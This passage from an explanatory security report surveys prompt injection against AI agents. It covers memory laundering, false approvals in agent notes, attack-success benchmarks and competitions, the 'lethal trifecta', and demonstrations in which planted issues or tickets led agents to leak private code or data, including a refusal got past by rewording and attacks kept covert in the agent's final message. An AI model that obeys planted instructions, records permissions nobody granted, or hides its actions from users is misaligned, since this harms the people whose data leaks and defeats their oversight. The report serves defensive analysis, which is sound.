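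On average, the models omitted 74.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their source and presented the remaining 17.8 per cent with more authority than they deserved. A model summarising a ticket can't avoid the problem by omitting the claim, because the summary has to include the reported fault. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, they kept it in 83.5 per cent of cases, but about two thirds of the kept claims had lost their source. Also telling the models to preserve who made the claim, and whether anyone had endorsed it, cut the share given too much authority from 55.8 to 9.9 per cent. The company could easily give its filing model the same instruction.

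Rewriting can even help an attacker. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow and a model records this as the user's own habit. The note keeps the action and its target but drops the wording that would identify it as an injection. When the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, the later attack succeeded in 93.3 per cent of purpose-built cases and 49.0 per cent of cases based on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A filter for injection wording changed neither figure. The models tested were small and older, and their instructions did not mention tracking sources, so the rates probably overstate the danger with a current model.

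An attacker may also want to change the summary itself. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarise security logs, which record activity on computer systems. In 96 per cent of cases against naive defences, planted text that imitated the structure around a log made the model omit an attack, play it down or conclude that no action was necessary. The rate was still 38 per cent when the model could choose only from fixed outputs. In the example pipeline, the same technique could make a dangerous ticket look routine to an engineer who reads only the summary.

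### False approvals without an attacker

Models also record permissions that nobody granted, even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model write notes from a company's history, then gave a second model the notes and a request. In one case, a manager had allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier and later limited this to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The record had no authority to change the permission, but the first model added refreshments to the permission in its notes, and the second model placed the requested order.

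When the first model wrote free-text notes from the full history, the second model took the unauthorised action in 1.3 per cent of cases. The rate was 14.9 per cent when the first model updated its earlier notes from each new piece of history. It was 27.7 per cent when the notes were in a fixed data format, so the fixed format gave no protection. In the format tests, up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests looked permitted in the notes, and the second model acted on these false permissions 99.0 per cent of the time. It could not detect the error because it never saw the history.

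Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found far fewer false approvals in the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of context. On fresh test tasks, AI reviewers confirmed them in 1 of 1,044 summaries from one small open model and 14 of 1,094 from another. These are minimum figures because the reviewers read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged. The rates are also hard to compare with those of Cerruti and colleagues, who designed their cases around permissions that change.

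Of 42 false approvals that Chu traced, 21 followed a comment by someone who had no power to approve anything, such as a remark that a certain kind of edit needs no approval. Most of the others followed an approval that its owner had withdrawn. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral filler and reran the agents, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set they fell only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An outsider who can comment on a ticket could deliberately write that an edit needs no approval, and the comment would not have to look like an attack.

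### Memory as a further hop

The example pipeline starts each ticket with an empty context. Suppose the company gives its triage agent a file of notes so it can learn how the engineers like their tickets. After reading the hostile message, the agent might note that export faults go straight to "ready" with the diagnostic step included. It would then apply this note to the next honest customer's complaint, even if someone had deleted the hostile ticket.

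In the 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, the stored text had no effect until the application retrieved it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes two later attacks, on ChatGPT in September 2024 and on the coding tool Windsurf, in which the software added the stored instructions to every later session, whatever the user asked.

An agent can rebuild its notes from the original history. When Cerruti and colleagues had models do this after every third block of history, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent. Timing mattered in a small test on purchasing, where the rate was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the last misleading statements and 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires someone to have kept the history and a reliable record of who wrote each part.

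### What a provenance record would have to carry

*Provenance* is a record of who wrote a piece of text and what it passed through before the agent read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. A log of the example pipeline could show that the stranger's note led the coding agent to read the password, but the note would not justify reading it. A record that stored only the order of events would not show this difference.

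Xu and colleagues propose a record for stored memories that would also suit a ticket. Alongside the content, it holds the source, a level of trust, the history of rewrites, risk labels and a flag for anything that derives from outside. The levels of trust run from unknown and external text up to confirmed user decisions and system rules. Their rule for combining sources is

trust(claim) ≤ the lowest trust(source) among the sources that support the claim

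If the triage agent recommends the diagnostic step because the stranger suggested it, the recommendation still counts as external text, no matter how much private code the agent read. Only a recorded approval can raise its trust level. The approval must cover that person, target, kind of action and scope, so an engineer who agrees that exports are slow has not approved sending a password.

The platform's software has to write these fields, because a model that has just read the attacker's text might write whatever it suggests. In the scheme Xu and colleagues propose, the words "the user confirmed this" have no effect unless the software recorded a confirmation. The record also needs protection against later changes, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found this reported for few of the systems they reviewed.

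An ordinary ticket has fields that resemble such a record, but they answer different questions.

| What the coding agent would need to know | What an ordinary ticket shows |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each passage, and whether they had logged in | The account that created the ticket or comment |
| Which sources a summary or recommendation came from | The account that posted it |
| Whether the text has changed since someone vouched for it | The original author's name, even after another person's edit |
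| Which action an approval covers | A label on the whole ticket |

The filing model could add a line to the ticket stating that the text came from a public form. Zhan and colleagues tested something similar by giving agents notes with and without a description of the source. Agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3 per cent of cases without the description and 40.5 per cent with it. A separate trust label reduced the rate to 5.8 per cent, even when the note did not mention the source, and the agents completed legitimate tasks slightly more often than before. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still acted in 33.1 per cent of cases despite the label. This is a reason to have software enforce labels instead of relying on a model to follow them.

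The company could add a "source" field to its tickets and have the form's software record there that a stranger wrote the original message. But the triage agent's comment is a new text with a different author, and the tracker has nowhere to record that one sentence in the comment came from the stranger.

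## How often models follow instructions planted in tool data

The dishonest visitor's note does no harm if the coding agent ignores it, and most recent models ignore planted instructions most of the time. How often an attack works depends on the model, the attacker's skill and where the planted text appears.

### How a test works

Most tests have the same four parts:

1. **A user task.** The tester gives the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising the day's email.
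2. **A planted instruction.** The tester puts it in a tool result that the agent has to read to do the task.
3. **A check on the attacker's goal.** A program, or a second model acting as judge, establishes whether the agent did what the planted text asked, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address.
4. **A check on the user's task.** The tester also records whether the agent finished what the user wanted.

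The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Tests also check whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that can't complete any task will never carry out an attacker's instructions either. An agent can pass one check and fail the other in the same run, for example by summarising the email correctly but also forwarding the code as the attacker instructed.

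AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email, and it combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 pairs. Its standard attack is a message in a tool result, written as if it came from the user, that asks the agent to do something else first. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this attack succeeded between 19.6 and 41.8 per cent of the time on four models from 2024 and 2025.

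Many newer models resist the standard attack almost completely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's own model, Beam, and ten other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection used the tasks and standard attack from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with the same design. Reflection ran the tests in its own agent software, so the scores are not directly comparable with other published ones. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

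| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo tasks | User tasks completed, without and under attack | Attack success, AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% / 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% / 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% / 50.1% | 4.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 89.7% / 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% / 86.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% / 62.9% | 38.6% |
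| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% / 51.2% | 45.4% |

Nemotron's low rate partly reflects limited ability, since it completed few tasks even without an attack. A zero in the table is also only limited evidence of resistance, because every model faced the same fixed message, of a kind that has been public since 2024. Reflection notes that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. To measure that, testers need attackers who can revise their attempts after seeing them fail.

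### Direct and indirect attacks in the 2025 competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions with cash prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. They could attack directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, by planting text in data the agent read.

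| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. These rates are successes per user session. Dividing the competition's roughly 62,000 successes by the number of attempts gives only about 3.4 per cent, so the ratio between the columns is more informative than the percentages.

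The models in that competition are now old, but OpenAI has found a similar gap in newer ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. When the instructions arrived in outside content, attacks worked 3.77 per cent of the time on average. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, but a company still can't assume that a model that resists attacks from users will resist attacks in documents equally well.

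### A competition for indirect attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition limited to indirect attacks. The competition ran for three weeks in late 2025, with help from several AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

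In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job when it read something the attacker controlled. Eighteen scenarios involved an agent calling tools in areas such as finance or healthcare, 15 a coding agent in a software repository, and eight an agent operating a computer through its screen. Participants planted text where a real outsider could plausibly put it, such as in a code comment or a pull-request description. The harmful action was always close to the agent's job. In one scenario, the attack aimed to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

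#### Why an attack also had to stay hidden

Users normally read an agent's final message, not the long log of tool calls behind it. They may be able to stop a payment they never requested if the message mentions it, but they have no reason to check the log if the message describes only the work they asked for.

The organisers therefore used two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a model scored the final message on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the first and two used only the second.

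This requirement makes the published success rates lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and also passed the second check in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second check in only 23.7 per cent of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies harmful actions in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. For the example pipeline, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because the agents work overnight and nobody reads their final messages in time to act on them.

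Lee and colleagues separately measured how often an attack is *covert*, meaning that it succeeds and the agent's final message doesn't reveal it. When they ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41.8 per cent of attempts succeeded and 34.7 per cent were covert, so a user who read only the final message would have missed most of the successful attacks.

Attacks with similar success rates can differ in how often they are covert. Two other attacks on Llama 3.3 70B each succeeded about 32 per cent of the time. One was covert in 2.6 per cent of attempts, while the other, which Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden, was covert in 23.8 per cent.

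Whether an agent's final message reveals the attack seems to depend largely on the order of events, because the message tends to describe the last thing the agent did. In about 68 per cent of the cases where the message did not reveal the attack, the agent had gone back to the user's task after carrying it out. In about 71 per cent of the cases where the message did reveal it, the agent had stopped right after the attack. A correctly completed task is therefore poor evidence that the agent did nothing else.

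#### What the competition found

Some of the participants' attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 per cent. The rate was 4.8 per cent for Kimi K2 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. In the remaining 37, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

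More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a test of scientific reasoning, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other. Across all the models, the correlation between reasoning scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training method matters more.

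Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger to weaker ones. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none from the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

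Text that imitated the model's own reasoning was the most successful general strategy, but its success rate of 4.3 per cent was only slightly higher than those of the next strategies. This is what one would expect from Ye and colleagues' work on style and role markers. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so the strategy may work differently when a model reasons before it acts.

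#### How far to trust the rates

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in one turn because participants, unlike a real attacker, could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked the vendors to switch off filters that normally screen for attacks.

These conditions helped the participants, but their skill still limited the result. OpenAI later built a copy of the arena and compared how well GPT-Red and human attackers did against GPT-5.1. The humans found a working attack in 13 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84 per cent. A success rate from a competition therefore depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the model.

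### Newer models

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection's report. Developers now use a benchmark based on this work. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score.

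In July 2026, Anthropic published results from the new benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 *system card*, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
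| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

For a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported these figures for its own models and helped develop the benchmark. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models in the competitions, so a developer can train against attacks much like those in the benchmark. This is a good use of the data, but the scores may overstate how well a model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

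OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". This claim only compares the model with an earlier one and doesn't include a rate that a customer could use in a calculation.

Browser agents have improved the most. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2 per cent of such situations.

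### The entry point matters

The LivePI benchmark shows how much the success of a planted instruction can depend on where the model reads it. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a virtual machine with working email, chat, files and web access. They planted instructions in each of these channels and tested five models on the same 169 cases, with goals such as forwarding private email and switching off the firewall.

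| Where the instruction was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
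| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it passed messages from any group member, even a stranger, to the model with the user's role marker, although it marked tool results correctly. The attack messages also addressed the agent directly, as a user's request would, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the marker and how much from the wording.

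Attacks on Opus 4.6, the strongest model, succeeded in 18 cases, 15 of them in group chats. Without those 15, the attack success rate would have been about 2 per cent instead of 10.7. The group chat cases came from a fault in the surrounding software, which a better model would not have fixed.

The repository row contains only four cases per model, so its percentages are rough. In those cases, the attacker's instructions were in program code that the agent fetched and ran, not in text meant to persuade it. The email row is probably the closest match to the feedback form in the example pipeline, because in both a stranger's message arrives as tool output, but its rates still vary by model, from 2 to 20 per cent.

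### What happens when the attacker can try again

The company's feedback form has no login, so the dishonest visitor can send as many messages as he likes. If each one has a probability p of success, it fails with probability 1 − p. All n messages fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to three of the rates above.

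| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark) | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition) | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

If each attempt has a small probability p of success, the attacker reaches an even chance of at least one success after about 0.69/p attempts, which is 139 at a rate of 0.5 per cent and 347 at 0.2 per cent. Halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, but a script can submit several hundred forms in an afternoon. Only hostile messages count as attempts, so receiving more honest complaints doesn't make a company less safe.

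#### Why the formula can overstate the risk

The formula assumes that attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Measurements suggest that it overestimates how often attacks succeed over a long series. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of single attempts, 33.6 per cent of series of ten and 63 per cent of series of 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 per cent for 100.

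The main reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Participants in the competition never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Suppose those 24 were unbreakable and the other 13 were equally easy to break. An overall success rate of 0.5 per cent would then mean about 1.4 per cent in each of the 13. After 500 attempts on one scenario chosen at random, an attacker's chance of success would be about 35 per cent, instead of the 92 per cent expected if every scenario had the average rate, because he would probably have picked an unbreakable one.

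A company doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario its pipeline resembles. It may also notice a flood of strange tickets and close the form before the attacker succeeds.

#### Why it can understate the risk

Attackers can learn from failed attempts. In the example pipeline, the triage agent posts its comments in public, so the visitor can see how it responded to each message and adjust the next one. He can also practise on the same model through his own account without the company noticing. Once an attack works, he can reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. After a first success, the chance that the next attempt works is therefore far higher than 0.5 per cent.

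Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Reflection reports that single attempts at indirect injection rarely worked, but that a persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

### One model, many rates

The published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why it is difficult for a company to decide whether the risk is acceptable by looking up its model's attack success rate and putting it into the formula. The results in the last two rows come from Anthropic's tests of its own browser extension.

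| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the late-2025 competition | 0.5% |
| Rerun of successful attacks from the competition, found on any model | 2.5% |
| Single strong attack in Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% |
| Automated attacker against the browser extension, no added safeguards | 8.0% |
| Same attacker, with Anthropic's improved safeguards | 1.4% |

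The highest rate is 16 times the lowest, although every test used the same model. The competition rate is low partly because it includes all participants' failed experiments and counts mainly attacks that stayed hidden. The rerun excluded the failed experiments, and the browser tests used an attacker that combined techniques already known to work.

Other models show similar gaps. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 per cent of the time and by the 200th attempt 78.6 per cent of the time. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, but VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03 per cent for an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, before Anthropic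 added its safeguards.

Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models in the benchmark quoted by Schneier on Security, but the least resistant in OpenAI's own indirect tests, at 3.77 per cent, compared with 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna.

The example pipeline differs from all of these tests. The visitor's task is harder than that of the competition's participants because he can't read the agents' instructions or earlier steps. His technical note also has to go through the filing model and the triage agent before the coding agent acts on it, and either might drop it. But the triage agent's comment may repeat his recommendation under a company account, which no ordinary benchmark includes, and he doesn't have to hide anything from a user.

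The company could instead measure the rate itself by sending planted messages through a copy of its pipeline and checking whether the coding agent acts on them. This would test its own models, instructions and permissions, but it would take many attempts to produce a reassuring result. Even if 300 independent messages all failed, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be 1 per cent, since a rate that high produces 300 straight failures about one time in 20.

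## How harmless integrations combine into a path for data theft

An attacker who gets an agent to follow his instructions can use only the tools the agent already has. In the example pipeline, the triage agent can search the company's private code and post comments that anyone can read. An attacker who steered it for two steps could have it fetch a source file and paste the contents into a public comment, even though the agent can't edit code, run programs or open web pages.

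Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives this combination a name. Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- an *outbound channel*, which is any action that carries data to a place where an attacker can read it

An agent can leak secrets to an outsider in this way only if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has an outbound channel. If it has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads no untrusted content, the attacker can't reach it, and if it has no outbound channel, the data stays inside the company.

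Outbound channels are easy to overlook. A tool that loads an image from the web can send data out, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks or a reply to a customer's ticket can also carry the text out.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

The table shows what each of the triage agent's three MCP servers would contribute if it were the agent's only integration.

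| Integration | Untrusted content | Private data | Outbound channel | What an attacker could do with this integration alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Yes, visitors' messages | No, its tickets are public | Yes, public comments | Make the agent post a silly comment |
| Private code | No, only employees write it | Yes | No | Nothing, since he can't reach the agent |
| Internal documents | No, only employees write them | Yes | No | Nothing, since he can't reach the agent |

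A security reviewer could approve each integration in the table on its own, because the tracker reveals only what was already public and the other two servers only answer requests from inside the company. But once the company connects the tracker and the code to the same agent, a stranger's message can lead the agent to post private code in a public comment.

Neither server's operator would notice anything wrong. The code server receives a search and the tracker receives a comment, each from an account allowed to make it. Only the company, which connected both servers to one agent, can see that the text of the comment came from the search.

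### Counting the routes

A route for theft consists of one untrusted source, one private store and one outbound channel, all within reach of the same agent. If an agent has s sources, p private stores and c channels, then

number of routes = s × p × c

In the original pipeline, the triage agent has one source (visitors' messages), two stores (the code and the documents) and one channel (public comments), which makes two routes. The coding agent has two sources (visitors' messages and package documentation), two stores (the code and the test database's password) and one channel (its internet connection), which adds four more routes.

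Suppose the company merges the two agents into one to save on upkeep. The merged agent has two sources, three stores and two channels, so the number of routes doubles from 6 to 12 even though the company has connected nothing new. If the company then connects the support mailbox and the error monitor, the agent has four sources and 24 routes.

| Change to the merged agent | Calculation | Routes |
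|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 |
| Repair one source so that it can't carry instructions | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Add a fifth source | 5 × 3 × 2 | 30 |
| Remove one private store | 4 × 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Close one outbound channel | 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 |
| Close both outbound channels | 4 × 3 × 0 | 0 |

Each source accounts for six routes. If a company repairs its error monitor and then connects a calendar, it has 24 routes again, even if the repair was perfect. Closing a channel removes more routes than repairing a source does, because the agent has only two channels.

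The number of routes doesn't measure risk, because some routes are much easier to use than others. Anyone can fill in the feedback form, while planting text in a popular package takes more work. An attacker needs only one route, so going from 24 to 18 may not make the company noticeably safer if the feedback form is one of the remaining sources.

### The argument and its premises

The count supports the view that an agent is exposed through everything it reads. Noma Security puts this view in a sentence quoted in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*: "The agent's context window is also its attack surface." The argument for it rests on four premises:

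1. A model can't reliably decide whether to follow an instruction by looking at where it came from.
2. Any passage in the context can influence any later tool call, including calls to unrelated tools.
3. Outsiders can write some of what the agent reads, and the company can't clean or close all of those entry points without giving up work it wants done.
4. The same agent can reach private data and an outbound channel.

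If all four are true, fixing one integration still leaves open every route that starts from another source. This holds even if some passages are more dangerous than others, as long as any passage an outsider could have written may let that outsider use all of the agent's tools, whichever integration delivered it.

The first premise still holds, but less strongly than in June 2025, when Willison wrote that a model asked to summarise a web page had "a very good chance" of obeying a planted request to steal data. The most resistant models now withstand nearly all single attempts, but an attacker who can submit text through a public form can keep trying.

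The second premise describes the ordinary agent loop, which a developer can change by adding software that blocks certain combinations of tool calls. Whether the third holds depends on the agent's job. An agent that tidies a team's notes may never read text from outsiders, though the company has to be sure that those notes don't contain customers' emails. The fourth is a choice the company makes when it connects its tools.

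### Four demonstrations

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on widely used products. Each of the four attacks below began with an issue or a support ticket.

| Product | Entry point | Authority used | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 | Issue in a public repository | The user's GitHub account | Pull request in the public repository |
| Atlassian's MCP server, June 2025 | Support ticket from outside the company | A support engineer's account | The ticket itself |
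| Supabase's MCP server, 2025 | Customer's support message | A database account with elevated access | The same support conversation |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows ("GitLost"), July 2026 | Issue in a public repository | A token that could read a private repository | Public comment on the issue |

All four attacks were demonstrations in test set-ups, with no known victims. Invariant Labs, Cato Networks and Noma, which carried out three of them, also sell protection against such attacks.

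#### GitHub's MCP server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. The researchers planted instructions in an issue in the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at that repository's open issues.

The agent read the planted issue and fetched information from the private repositories. It then opened a pull request in the game's repository that revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

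Invariant Labs says the problem isn't in the code of GitHub's server and argues that GitHub couldn't solve it by patching the server alone. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this attack when the agent moved from the game's repository to a private one.

#### Atlassian's MCP server

Waizel and colleagues at Cato Networks submitted a hostile ticket through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling customer requests. When a support engineer used an AI model to process the ticket, the model fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. The attacker never connected directly to Atlassian's MCP server.

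In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, a post about the demonstration, Willison (2025) pointed out that Atlassian's server supplied the whole trifecta because it could read private data, read tickets from the public, and reply to them. He knew of no fix and found it hard to see what Atlassian could repair. He suggested requiring a person's approval before the server posted any reply that an attacker might see.

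#### Supabase's MCP server

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration by a team called General Analysis, in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions planted by an attacker posing as a customer. The agent follows them, reading private tables and writing their contents into the support conversation, where the attacker can see them.

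The database had *row-level security*, a set of rules about which rows of a table each account may read. It applied the rules correctly, but they didn't stop the attack because the agent used an account that was exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that its MCP server bypasses the rules, but concedes that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did.

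Supabase added that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through its MCP server, but it accepted the main point that an agent connected to a live database without further safeguards can expose the data in it.

#### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, lets a team describe a task in plain language for an agent to carry out when something happens in a repository. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how Noma attacked a workflow that answers newly assigned issues. The planted issue looked like a list of follow-up questions from a sales executive, one of which asked about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

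The model refused the request when it stood alone. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model complied when Noma reworded the request to look like a continuation of an existing task. Levi found the wording by trying variations, as a real attacker would.

MCP.Directory's *GitLost* examines the published configuration, which was fairly cautious. The agent had read-only access to GitHub and could publish only a single comment. One MCP server controlled which repositories the agent could read, and another controlled which actions it could take. Neither checked whether the text of the comment came from a private repository. The leaked file was a test document of a few words, but the agent could have leaked any other file the token could read in the same way.

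In each of these cases, a single vendor's integration or product supplied all three parts of the trifecta. The cases show that the combination is dangerous, but none involved a theft across several vendors' tools. They were also the cases a single owner had the best chance of fixing. The Sentry attack is closer to a combination across vendors, since Sentry delivered the text and the damage came through the agent's access to the developer's terminal.

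### Harm without an outbound channel

Closing the outbound channels keeps secrets inside the company, but a stranger can still make an agent change things. Security engineers call this a loss of *integrity*, meaning that data is no longer correct or someone without authority has altered it. This kind of attack needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can change something.

In the example pipeline, a visitor could get the triage agent to set the "ready" label on a feature he wants, so that the coding agent builds it overnight. He could also get the triage agent to treat another customer's report of a security hole as a low-priority duplicate. If the company lets the agent delete duplicates, the report might disappear. These changes are hard to notice because each looks like an ordinary triage mistake.

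The merged agent from the route count can change labels and edit code without using either outbound channel. Each of the four sources could trigger either action, so eight routes to a harmful change remain even after the company has reduced the routes for theft to zero. The Rule of Two, a later guideline for designing agents, covers this by grouping changes to data with outbound communication.

Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not carry out, a longer attack of this kind. The attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a feature request containing planted instructions. When a product manager uses AI to draft a reply, the instructions make the agent add a comment to every open issue, with a link to what looks like an internal page. Because the link appears in the company's own tracker, a tester has little reason to suspect it. The tester clicks it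 the next day, and the page installs malware.

*Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's account of how it designed Agentic Workflows, also describes how an agent with no access to secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests, or insert offensive links. GitHub's software therefore holds back the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then checks their type, number and content. A limit of three pull requests per run prevents a flood of them, but it would not stop the agent from putting one wrong label on an important ticket.

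### The case for misconfiguration

Many developers blame these incidents on whoever set up the agent, and in GitLost they have good evidence. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones. To read other private repositories, it needs an additional credential, which an administrator has to create and install.

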